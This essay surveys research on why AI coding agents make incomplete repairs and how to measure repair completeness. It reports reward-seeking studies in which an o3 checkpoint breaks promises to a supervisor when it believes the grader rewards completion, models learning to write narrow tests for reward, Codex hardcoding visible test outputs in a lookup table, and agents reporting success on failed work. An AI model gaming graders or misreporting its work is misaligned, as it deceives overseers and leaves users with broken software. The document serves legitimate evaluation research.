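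The MONA case is deliberately artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer", and they believe this affected what it learned. More importantly, in the training methods described earlier, hidden tests normally decide the reward rather than the agent's own, so an agent that relies on a narrow test risks losing the reward. The MONA case shows that models can learn to write narrow tests when doing so earns reward, but most repair agents aren't trained that way.

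### Tests that capture one symptom of several

A test can also be too narrow without any such incentive. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that writes a reproduction test, edits the code, reruns the test and submits. They replaced its test-writing step with each of three specialized tools. Using GPT-5.4, the original agent fixed 74 of 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, while the versions with the specialized tools fixed 71, 71 and 73.

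Some of the tools' tests were wrong and still failed after the developers' fix. Valid tests hardly helped either. On bugs where a tool had written a valid test, one version fixed one fewer than the original agent, another fixed the same number, and the third fixed two more.

Guo and colleagues then inspected the bugs that the original agent had fixed but a version of it with a valid test had not. They found a recurring pattern in which the repair had to do several things, the test checked only one of them, and the agent stopped when the test passed.

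In one of these bugs, Django's administration pages showed Chinese characters as codes instead of readable text. The fault affected both a form for editing the data and a page for viewing it, but the test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch, but the viewing page still showed codes. This is a surface repair, and the viewing page is like the refund routine in the invoice example.

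The researchers' agent, SWE-Doctor, first lists every behavior the issue requires and writes a separate test for each. It runs these tests in a debugger to trace the cause, then checks that the patch covers the whole list before submitting it. Averaged across five models, it solved 59.4 percent of the Python bugs tested from SWE-bench Pro, 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more than two simpler agents. Removing either the multiple tests or the debugging stage reduced the gain.

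All three agents used the same models, so some of the simpler agents' failures came from how they worked and not from a lack of ability. However, SWE-Doctor lists only behavior that the issue report supports, so a complaint about one invoice wouldn't lead it to write a refund test.

### Anticipating the grader

Training could explain why agents accept such narrow evidence. An agent that has attempted thousands of graded repairs may have learned what graders usually check. If they mostly test the reported behavior, a passing reproduction script is a good sign that the repair will be rewarded, and searching for other damage adds work without increasing the reward. This explanation assumes more than the earlier arithmetic, which showed that training can strengthen a common kind of repair even if the agent has no concept of a grader.

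Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. Their study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab. They use the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models beliefs that put the two in conflict:

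1. They prepared two sets of artificial documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers used training to make the claims part of what the model believed.
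3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate of list comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them, minus the rate in the copy whose grader prefers loops. The gap would be 100 points if both copies always followed the grader, and −100 if both always followed the other authority. The opposing authority is necessary because, without it, a model might follow the grader's preference to please users, assuming they shared it.

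The researchers applied this method to several checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

They then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives these rates of promise-breaking:

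| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training made the model respond more strongly, in both directions, to what it believed would be rewarded. When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more often than the earlier checkpoint did. If repair agents behave similarly, an agent that expects a thorough grader might do more thorough work.

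There is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model consistently sided with the authority it had learned to flatter.

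But this experiment concerns promises and coding style, not repairs. A model that breaks a promise has information about both options, whereas an agent that leaves the refund routine broken may never have come across it. The checkpoints also came from an older model without safety training, so the 87 percent figure doesn't describe released products. Newer models do sometimes show awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, but this doesn't show that the awareness changed the model's work.

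### The case for fixed habits

An agent could also stop early out of habit, without any idea of what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can cheat this way, for instance by always skipping difficult tests without thinking about rewards. They also mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. A repair agent might similarly have learned to find the code, edit it, run a script and submit, and might keep doing so whatever it believed about its grader.

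Agents seem to have fixed ways of working. *Beyond Resolution Rates* compares 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Regardless of the task and the size of the patch it required, an agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately, and one using Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the ninth or tenth step. Among six agents the researchers examined closely, the strong ones spent 35 to 37 percent of their steps on testing for both simple and complex patches, and the weak ones spent 12 to 19 percent. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 sessions and likewise reports that agents with nearly the same scores have different, reproducible workflows, recognizable across projects and programming languages.

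This evidence shows that an agent's routine changes little from task to task, but the routine could still depend on the grader. Neither study changed what the agents believed about grading, so an agent might follow the same routine everywhere because it expects the same kind of grader everywhere.

Both views allow that training created the behavior, and they differ mainly over what would change it. If an agent is anticipating its grader, making it believe that graders test refunds should lead it to look for the refund routine. If it is following a fixed habit, that belief should make little difference, and only further training on different rewards would help. Researchers could check this by repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment with documents about how graders judge repairs.

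### What each explanation predicts

The remaining explanations are limited search, limited ability, narrow instructions and low effort, which give training a smaller role. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Explanation | What should make repairs more complete | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent anticipates its grader | A belief that graders check the other consequences | Extra time, if the agent expects only a narrow check |
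| Fixed habit | Training on different rewards | New beliefs about graders |
| Limited search | Showing the agent all the affected code | Asking for a complete repair without saying where to look |
| Limited ability | A stronger model | More information or more time |
| Narrow instructions | A request that makes a complete repair the goal | More information about the code |
| Low effort | More steps, or more reasoning before each step | A new definition of success |

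### How much of the necessary code agents find

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured search separately from repair. They gave agents 848 issues from 203 projects and asked for the five most relevant regions of code for each issue. To decide which lines were essential, they started with the code that strong models had read in every successful attempt, had a model add a few passages that seemed important, and checked the results by hand.

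Five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running GPT-5.4, identified 64 to 68 percent of the right files but only 14 to 19 percent of the essential lines. The line figure probably understates how well they searched, because it counts only the five regions that an agent named, not everything it read, and the essential code averaged 1,578 lines per issue.

To test how much this matters for repairs, the researchers also took 150 of the issues, hid all the code except the regions a search had selected, and asked another agent to fix the problem. That agent fixed 41 to 50 percent of the issues when given the regions chosen by the five general agents, and 59.7 percent when given exactly the essential code. CoSIL, a search tool that follows the links between pieces of code, found 79 percent of the essential lines, and the agent fixed 59.3 percent of the issues when given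 CoSIL's selections.

Better search therefore helped, as the search explanation predicts. But about 40 percent of the repairs failed even when the agent had all the essential code and nothing else. Limited ability probably explains many of those failures, though the artificial restriction may have caused some.

In another test, the researchers revealed the essential code a quarter at a time. On a set of easier issues, the success rate stayed low until the agent could see half of that code, then jumped when the visible share rose from 50 to 75 percent. An agent seems to need several pieces of evidence together before it can make the right repair. Adding irrelevant code did little harm once most of the essential code was visible. On harder issues, seeing more of the essential code helped much less, which again suggests that the agent's ability was limited.

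*ContextBench* (2026) instead measures how much of the necessary code agents gather before writing a patch. Software developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues by tracing what the reference patch depended on. On a subset of 500 issues, agents gathered 31 percent of the necessary lines with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 percent with Devstral 2, 59 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61 percent with GPT-5, all models from 2025. More elaborate search systems did not consistently help. With GPT-5, the basic mini-SWE-agent found a larger share of the necessary lines than any of four more complex agents.

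Agents often looked at necessary code and then didn't use it in the patch. For example, an agent could read the refund routine and still submit the one-line patch. On the benchmark's scale for this loss, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20, while the other two models scored about 0.43.

*SWE-Explore* bases its choice of essential code on attempts that passed the tests, and *ContextBench* starts from the developers' patch. Like other checks that rely on existing fixes, both benchmarks may therefore miss consequences that everyone overlooked.

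### Agents asked to fix what is already fixed

Instructions can change an agent's decision without giving it new information about the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the developers' fix is already in place. The agent receives the original issue as if the problem still existed. It should leave the code alone, though it may add tests or documentation. The five models tested made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even when the project's history was available to show the recent fix.

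The wording of the request had a large effect. The table shows how often two models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue with no further instruction | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

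ETH Zurich reports a larger gain for GPT-5.4 mini in a blog post about the same line of work, with a different mix of tasks. The model's success rate rose from 24 to 77 percent when it was told it could leave the code unchanged, but reached 30 percent when it was told only to reproduce the fault first.

The records of Claude Sonnet 4.6's work suggest that permission to change nothing mattered because, without it, the model often edited code that it knew needed no repair. When told to reproduce the fault and then fix it, the model recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent of sessions. With the added permission, this rose only to 81.0 percent, but the model left the code alone much more often. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's behavior depends on what it believes would count as success.

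Narrow instructions could explain this, but the agents may also be anticipating a grader. The researchers suspect that agents acquired this tendency in reinforcement learning, where most tasks require a change and leaving the program unchanged earns no reward. They didn't compare models trained on different tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

A second experiment is closer to surface repair. The researchers took 150 tasks and applied a patch from a weak model, GPT-5 nano, that had failed to resolve the issue. The agents then had to notice that the problem was still there and finish the job. This table compares how often they edited the code in the two experiments when they received only the issue:

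| State of the code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed, so no edit needed | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Partly or wrongly fixed, so an edit needed | 29.3% | 22.7% |

Neither model edited code more often when it needed editing. The two sets of tasks differ, and the second contains only problems that GPT-5 nano couldn't solve, so we shouldn't read much into the exact gaps. Still, the agents were clearly poor at telling a finished repair from an unfinished one. They resolved 8.7 and 5.3 percent of the partly fixed tasks, compared with 27.3 and 24.4 percent of the same tasks without the bad patch. The half-finished repair seems to have kept them from noticing the remaining problem.

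Telling the models that they could leave a program unchanged made this worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then edited only 18.7 percent of the programs that still needed work, and GPT-5.4 mini edited 6.4 percent. The instruction made the models less likely to edit any program, but no better at judging which ones needed edits. A request to "fix everything affected" might produce more complete repairs but also more unnecessary edits. Accurate guidance doesn't ensure a complete repair either. In the FLAWED security study, about a third of the patches failed despite it.

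### Whether more effort would help

More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini avoid needless edits in FixedBench. When Gloaguen and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest of four settings, the share of tasks on which it correctly left the code alone rose only from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, well within the margin of error. That counts against low effort as the cause of needless edits. It doesn't show whether low effort makes agents stop too early, because the researchers didn't vary reasoning effort on the partly fixed tasks.

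The evidence from ordinary repairs looks more favorable at first. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), as did those that devoted more of their work to testing (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average, 44.0 compared with 39.6. Every agent took more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, by 14 to 112 percent, but this doesn't show that extra work is useless, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

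These are correlations, and stronger models may be better at reading code and at repairing it. One agent solved 78 percent of the tasks while spending only 0.1 percent of its steps on testing, so a strong model doesn't always need to test. Longer instructions didn't reliably produce more work either. The agent program OpenHands has a prompt about 16 times as long as SWE-agent's, but the two programs produced similar numbers of testing actions. With Claude 4 Sonnet, their success rates differed by only about 4 points. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about 19 points better in OpenHands, so detailed guidance may help weaker models more.

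Records of an agent's steps are not enough to determine why it failed. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) presents a tool for finding where failed and successful sessions diverge, but it does not explain why a particular session failed. An agent that reads only one file, for example, may be unable to find the next one, or it may have learned that one file is usually enough.

Limited search isn't fully separate from training. An agent that treats its passing script as the end of the job has no reason to keep reading, so a habit learned from rewards would look like poor search in *SWE-Explore* and *ContextBench*. The search explanation is strongest where showing an agent more code leads to a better repair, as it did for some of the issues in *SWE-Explore*, and weakest where the agent already has the relevant information and doesn't act on it. For example, Greenblatt's setup script had plainly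 failed when the model reported success, and in some sessions Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized that a bug was fixed and edited the code anyway.

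## Tests of combined features and of successive requests

SWE-bench tests a patch once and then discards it. Nobody goes on to use the repaired software or asks the agent to change it again. Researchers have tried to expose the consequences that such a test misses by testing several features together, or by giving the agent a series of requests that build on its earlier work.

### Testing features together

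Suppose the tests for the billing software check invoices, refunds and the accounts separately. A combined test could issue invoice 1042, refund it, and check that the two amounts cancel out. Another could compare the invoice with the amount the export sends to the accounts.

| Combined test | Original program | One-line patch | Complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice minus refund should be zero | $53.94 − $53.94 = $0.00, passes | $53.95 − $53.94 = $0.01, fails | $53.95 − $53.95 = $0.00, passes |
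| Invoice should match the accounts | $53.94 and $53.95, fails | $53.95 and $53.96, fails | $53.95 and $53.95, passes |

Both tests catch the one-line patch. Whoever writes them needs to know only that the figures should agree, not that the refund routine has its own copy of the calculation or that the export adds a cent. Unlike PatchDiff, these tests work even if the developers haven't already repaired the refund routine.

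*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 30 large programming tasks. In each, the agent writes a whole program from a specification instead of repairing an existing one. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads the JSON data format, to 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system. The agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The specification includes a warning that the features will be combined in use, and hidden tests check such combinations. The reference versions pass both sets of tests.

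The gap is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests that it passes.

In one task, the agent builds a database that answers SQL queries. One command links two tables, another groups records, and a third keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Listing the departments with more than ten employees requires all three, because the employees are in one table and the department names in another. Agents often wrote separate code for each command. Each piece passed its own visible tests, but the grouping code couldn't find the department names because they came from the linked table. One such database passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones.

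Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests on most tasks, whichever model they used, so those scores were a poor measure of the programs' quality. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on the procedure for choosing which version to improve next. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. On tasks with a reference version under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while on those above 25,000 lines it reached 100. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. But the fit is weak, as code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Some of the scores are also coarse, since the SQL task has 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points.

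### Cheating or inability

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". They argue that any gap above zero reflects reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

One of their cases clearly fits. Codex had to write a compiler for the language C, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. It put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it passed more visible tests. As with GenProg, this selection was enough to favor the worse program, without any further training.

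Such exploits were rare, however, and the researchers say the database failure wasn't deliberate. An agent that can't design a database whose commands share information would have the same 65-point gap. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits cheating.

An experiment that added visible tests of combined features helps to separate a lack of prompting from a lack of ability. If agents neglect combinations only because no visible test covers them, these tests should close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so those agents probably had the ability and lacked the prompting. But it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. The combinations in those tasks may have been too hard for the agents. Even the SQL result needs some caution, because harder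 visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score without raising the hidden one.

Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap either, which counts against low effort as the whole explanation.

Another compiler is a closer parallel to a repair that misses its consequences. Claude Opus 4.6 had built it under continuous human supervision and checked it against a public collection of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The public collection only checks that valid programs run correctly, so neither the model nor its supervisor had received any feedback on whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The true gap is probably larger,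 since half of the hidden tests came from that same collection.

### Twenty requests in a row

Hidden tests of combined features grade the work only once. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, instead had agents work on the same program through a series of requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change in the program's behavior.

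The agent starts a new conversation for every request. It receives the code as the previous request left it but remembers nothing of earlier conversations, and nobody tells it that the request is part of a chain. After each submission, the graders run the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, then issue the next request whatever the result. A submission that fails the tests for its own request is a silent miss, because the agent reported the work as finished and nobody corrected it.

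Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, the final program passed all the tests in 51 percent of attempts, ranging from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The models completed about 95 percent of requests when they took them one at a time, on code that had passed its tests.

Much of that drop is arithmetic. An agent that gets each request right 95 percent of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of getting 20 in a row right. The models averaged 39 percent on Cuadron and Gupta's stricter measure, which requires every request to pass immediately and nothing to break along the way. A constant rate of first failures predicts each model's strict result to within three points. The ordinary figure of 51 percent is higher because agents repair some of their mistakes before the end. The contrast between 95 and 51 percent therefore doesn't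 show by itself that one mistake leads to another.

The records do show how long mistakes last. In the first attempts at the chains, agents completed 73 percent of requests with every test passing. In 18 percent, an earlier failure remained but nothing new failed, and in 9 percent something new failed. Only 27 percent of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, usually within a request or two.

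The instructions may be part of the cause. They limited the agent to the current request, so an agent that noticed an old fault had some reason to leave it alone. A large codebase is a less likely cause, because half of the chains began with fewer than about 1,250 lines of code.

### Building on a mistake

An agent might fail a later request because its earlier code was wrong, or because that code worked but was hard to build on. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a program, one containing earlier changes written by developers and the other containing the agent's own. The agent had retried each of its changes until it passed the hidden tests for that change.

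The agents did almost equally well on both. Across eleven models, results on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and averaged 1 point worse. The comparison leaves out some difficult projects, though. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects never produced a usable version in which all the agent's earlier changes had passed.

Correctness mattered much more. The researchers took programs in which a model had just made a silent miss, gave the model the next request, and counted only failures of the new request's own tests. Because requests that follow a miss may be harder than average, the researchers also gave three of the models the same requests on the developers' code.

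| Model | Failure rate on the developers' code | Failure rate after the model's own silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Overall, requests built on a silent miss failed about twice as often. The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two models are clear.

Suppose that, in the invoice example, the firm asks for a monthly report of invoices minus refunds after the one-line patch. An agent could write the report correctly and still produce a figure that is a cent too high for some refunded sales. In BOBA-Bench, 73 percent of the requests after the first one in a chain use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced.

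Direct dependence may not fully explain the higher failure rate. The rate was also 14 to 26 points higher when the new request didn't touch the missed request's code, although these differences have wide margins of error.

Missed errors also accumulate. Models completed 91 to 97 percent of requests when no earlier request was failing, but only 61 to 83 percent when three or more were. These figures don't measure the effect of each extra error, because programs with several failures tend to come late in chains of requests that were already going badly.

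### How agents break their own earlier work

In 44 percent of the first failures in a chain, the new work had broken something that used to work, usually a feature the agent itself had built for an earlier request. In 38.5 percent of first failures, all the tests for the new request passed and only older behavior broke, so a grader that tested only the new request would have accepted the work.

In one example, from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 was for three markers that a programmer can place above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 was to let programmers use all three markers on one function. In a new conversation for this request, GPT-5.6 looked for older uses to preserve and concluded that there were none, because the markers were "only just added in the latest commit".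 It redesigned them, ran the project's tests and submitted the work. The new feature passed its hidden test, but the two markers no longer worked alone.

The agent found the relevant code and raised the right question, but it took the code's age as evidence that nobody relied on it. Limited search therefore doesn't explain this failure. Three other models and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests, while five models completed the request on their first attempt.

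Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and models from three families checked the requests, but people haven't reviewed them yet. After rerunning disputed cases, another model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17 percent) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The chain completion rates may therefore be somewhat too low. This matters less for the comparison between correct and faulty code, because both sides had the same requests and tests.

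### Agents as their own checkers

Agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions in BOBA-Bench, but a passing result was very weak evidence that a submission was correct. The hidden tests rejected 8.3 percent of the submissions that followed a passing run, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. Of the silent misses, 59 percent came after a passing run. The agents' rule of submitting once their own tests pass therefore offers almost no protection against the errors that remain.

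Sometimes the agent had better evidence and didn't use it. In at least 43 of 300 misses sampled from an earlier version of the experiment, a test was failing when it last appeared in the agent's own output, and that test later failed in grading.

Asking models to review finished work didn't help much either. Cuadron and Gupta paired wrong submissions with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models reviewed the submissions one at a time and could write and run tests. On average, they judged 53 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

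As reviewers, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong submissions. The three GPT models caught more errors but also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct submissions. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one in only 19 percent of pairs. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong submissions but only 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong submissions.

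Guo and colleagues' study of weak reviewers did not settle whether newer models would do better. These results suggest that a newer model alone isn't enough. But the test is unusually hard, because the agent that wrote each wrong submission had already missed its errors. Reviewers would probably catch more errors if some were obvious.

### What a bare complaint achieves

In another version of the experiment, the agent got one chance to repair each failed request before the next one arrived. It received the request again in a new conversation, with a message that verification had failed. The message didn't say what was wrong or where.

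On average, the share of chains completed rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. With the message, 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests passed after the next request, depending on the model, compared with 8 to 30 percent without it.

The message contained no information about the code, so in those cases the agent could find and fix the fault once it had a reason to look. This is evidence that limited ability didn't cause those misses. Similarly, changing the definition of success in FixedBench changed what agents did. For nine of the ten models, however, most of the failing tests still didn't pass, so limited ability or poor search may well explain many of the other misses.

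The extra repairs also increased the share of chains in which something that had worked broke at some point. The increase was 3 to 9 percentage points, and the average rose from about 35 percent to 41 percent. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again how the code fits together before repairing it.

A more specific complaint works better. When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its misses in one round, compared with 16.8 percent after the bare message. Even four rounds of the bare message repaired only 28.8 percent. The more specific message also led to more regressions, because the agent changed more code. For the billing software, "the refund for invoice 1042 is a cent short" should similarly help the agent more than "something is still wrong", but somebody has to notice the error first.

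Unjustified complaints also hurt performance. When the researchers rejected half of Claude Opus 5.5's correct submissions at random, it completed about as many chains as it had with no complaints.

### Chains of related bugs

*ChainSWE* is closer to ordinary repair than BOBA-Bench because it uses only bug reports, whereas BOBA-Bench mixes many kinds of change. It has 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Within a chain, the fixes change overlapping files, functions or classes. The researchers ran seven models in several set-ups and compared how often a model solved a bug when the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs were in place with how often it did so when working on top of its own fixes.

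In one chain from MONAI, the developers changed five files to fix a bug. The agent changed only the two that the issue named and left out supporting changes in the other three. For a later bug, it edited the right file correctly, but a test for that bug failed because the earlier changes were missing.

If the three missing changes were necessary to stop the reported fault, the first fix was a surface repair. But the developers may have included those changes to prepare for later work, in which case the agent could hardly have known about them. The researchers acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier bug reports.

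Of 663 failures on the second and third bugs, 318 (48 percent) were on bugs that the same model had solved when the developers' earlier fixes were in place. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug in one attempt and fail in the next. Where the researchers could trace such a failure to a single shared file, omissions in the earlier fix outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. This supports the view that incomplete work harms later repairs more than unnecessary edits do, although both were judged against the edits the developers chose to make.

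The size of the overall effect is uncertain. In the main results, models solved 58.9 percent of bugs on the developers' fixes and 36.5 percent on their own fixes. But an appendix that divides the bugs by source reports drops of only 2 to 10 points. It also lists rates above 37 percent on the models' own fixes for every source, which is inconsistent with an average of 36.5 percent.

The share of chains in which a model solved every bug fell much less, from 20.0 to 17.0 percent. The smaller drop makes sense because an agent that solves every bug never has to build on a failed fix. It also fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that an agent's correct code is nearly as good a starting point as developers' code.

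### What each kind of test can detect

The table applies the two designs to the invoice example.

| Consequence | Tests of combined features | Successive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refund routine | Detected if a test refunds a new invoice | Detected if an earlier test or a later request involves such a refund |
| Nightly export | Detected if a test compares the accounts with the invoice | Detected if the tests from an earlier request cover the export |
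| Old totals in the database | Detected only if a test starts with old records | Detected only if a later request uses old records |
| Documentation | Not detected | Detected at most indirectly, if it misleads the agent later |
| Warning to a person | Not detected | Not detected |

Tests of combined features can reveal a fault immediately, but someone has to think of the right combination. Successive requests need less foresight, because the project's history determines what the agent has to build next. They can still miss a fault if no later request or saved test depends on the affected behavior. Cuadron and Gupta point out that they can't count damage to behavior that no test covers, so regressions are probably more common than they report.

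Neither design does much to cover data, documentation or people. In BOBA-Bench, this is because the researchers told the model that wrote the requests, "Anything not exercised by the tests does not exist for this task". If the developers had also corrected old records or updated a manual, the request would leave that out unless a test checked it.

The BOBA-Bench graders also see only the code the agent saves to the project. An agent that isn't authorized to change last year's totals might warn the firm about them in its closing message, but it would get the same score as one that said nothing.

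Documentation could still matter indirectly, because an agent starts each new conversation with only the project to learn from. If GPT-5.6 had recorded during request 8 that programmers could use the cleo markers alone, it might have preserved that behavior during request 9. Graders would then see the note's benefit, but only because a later request happened to put that behavior at risk.

A failed test in either design shows that something went wrong, but nobody has listed all the consequences that the agent had to handle. Without that list, the agent's consequence recall, the share of those consequences that it handled, can't be calculated.

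## How to score the completeness of a repair

To calculate consequence recall, someone has to list what a repair must cover, check each item and add up the results. None of the benchmarks described so far does all three. CNCF's Kubernetes experiment graded completeness, but only against the contributors' own fix. The method below is a proposal, though researchers have already tried many of its parts separately.

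### Step 1: List the required consequences

The evaluation's designers should finish the list before any agent attempts the repair, so that the agents' patches can't influence it. They need to look in several places, because they will find different things in each.

| Where to look | What it reveals in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Code that uses the faulty result | The nightly export |
| Code that resembles the faulty code | The refund routine |
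| Stored data that the faulty code produced | Old totals in the database |
| Documentation that describes the behavior | The truncation rule |
| Later changes by the developers | Anything they had to correct after their first fix |

An ordinary text search isn't reliable enough for the first of these. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes volunteers pruning a huge AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One change deleted eight items that seemed unused. The proof stopped compiling because a text search had missed a use of one item where its name came after a dot. Three minutes later, a second change restored six of the items.

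The researchers then compared text searches with the compiler's record of what uses what. A simple search found 16.1 percent of the uses in other files, and a more careful one found 45.2 percent. Lean, the language of the proof, allows several ways of referring to the same item, so searches may do better in other languages. Still, designers should use the compiler's record where one exists. The record won't reveal the refund routine, though, because that routine never calls the invoice function.

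Later changes can take a long time to appear. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 open-source projects. Half of the fixes arrived more than 293 days after the version of the code that agents were given. If follow-up repairs are similarly slow, a list of them compiled soon after a fix will leave some out.

The list of required consequences also needs a limit. Lieret and colleagues kept a bug only if someone could tell from the project itself that the behavior was wrong, for instance from its documentation, its existing tests or a standard it refers to. Three models judged each bug three times, and a single objection excluded it. This removed 40 percent of the candidates. Three of four human reviewers agreed with the models on 98 percent of a sample of 50 bugs. The same rule would work for the list. The refund routine belongs on it because anyone who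 reads the routine can see the same truncation.

Designers could avoid much of this work by planting the fault themselves. They could take a correct billing program, put the truncation into both the invoice function and the refund routine, and make the export add a cent. Running the faulty program for a simulated year would fill the database with wrong totals. The designers would then know every consequence of the fault, as Luo and colleagues did with their planted security flaws. Planted faults may be tidier than real ones, though, so a good evaluation would include both.

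### Estimating what the list misses

For a real fault, nobody knows whether the list is complete. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked. Software researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection missed.

Suppose two reviewers work separately on a larger fault. One lists 8 required consequences and the other lists 6, with 4 in common, so together they have found 10. The first reviewer found 4 of the second reviewer's 6 items, or two thirds. If the first reviewer also found two thirds of all the consequences, there must be 12:

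estimated total = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

The combined list is therefore probably missing about two items.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six formulas of this kind by simulating 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, performed best. Here it gives (9 × 7) / 5 − 1 = 11.6.

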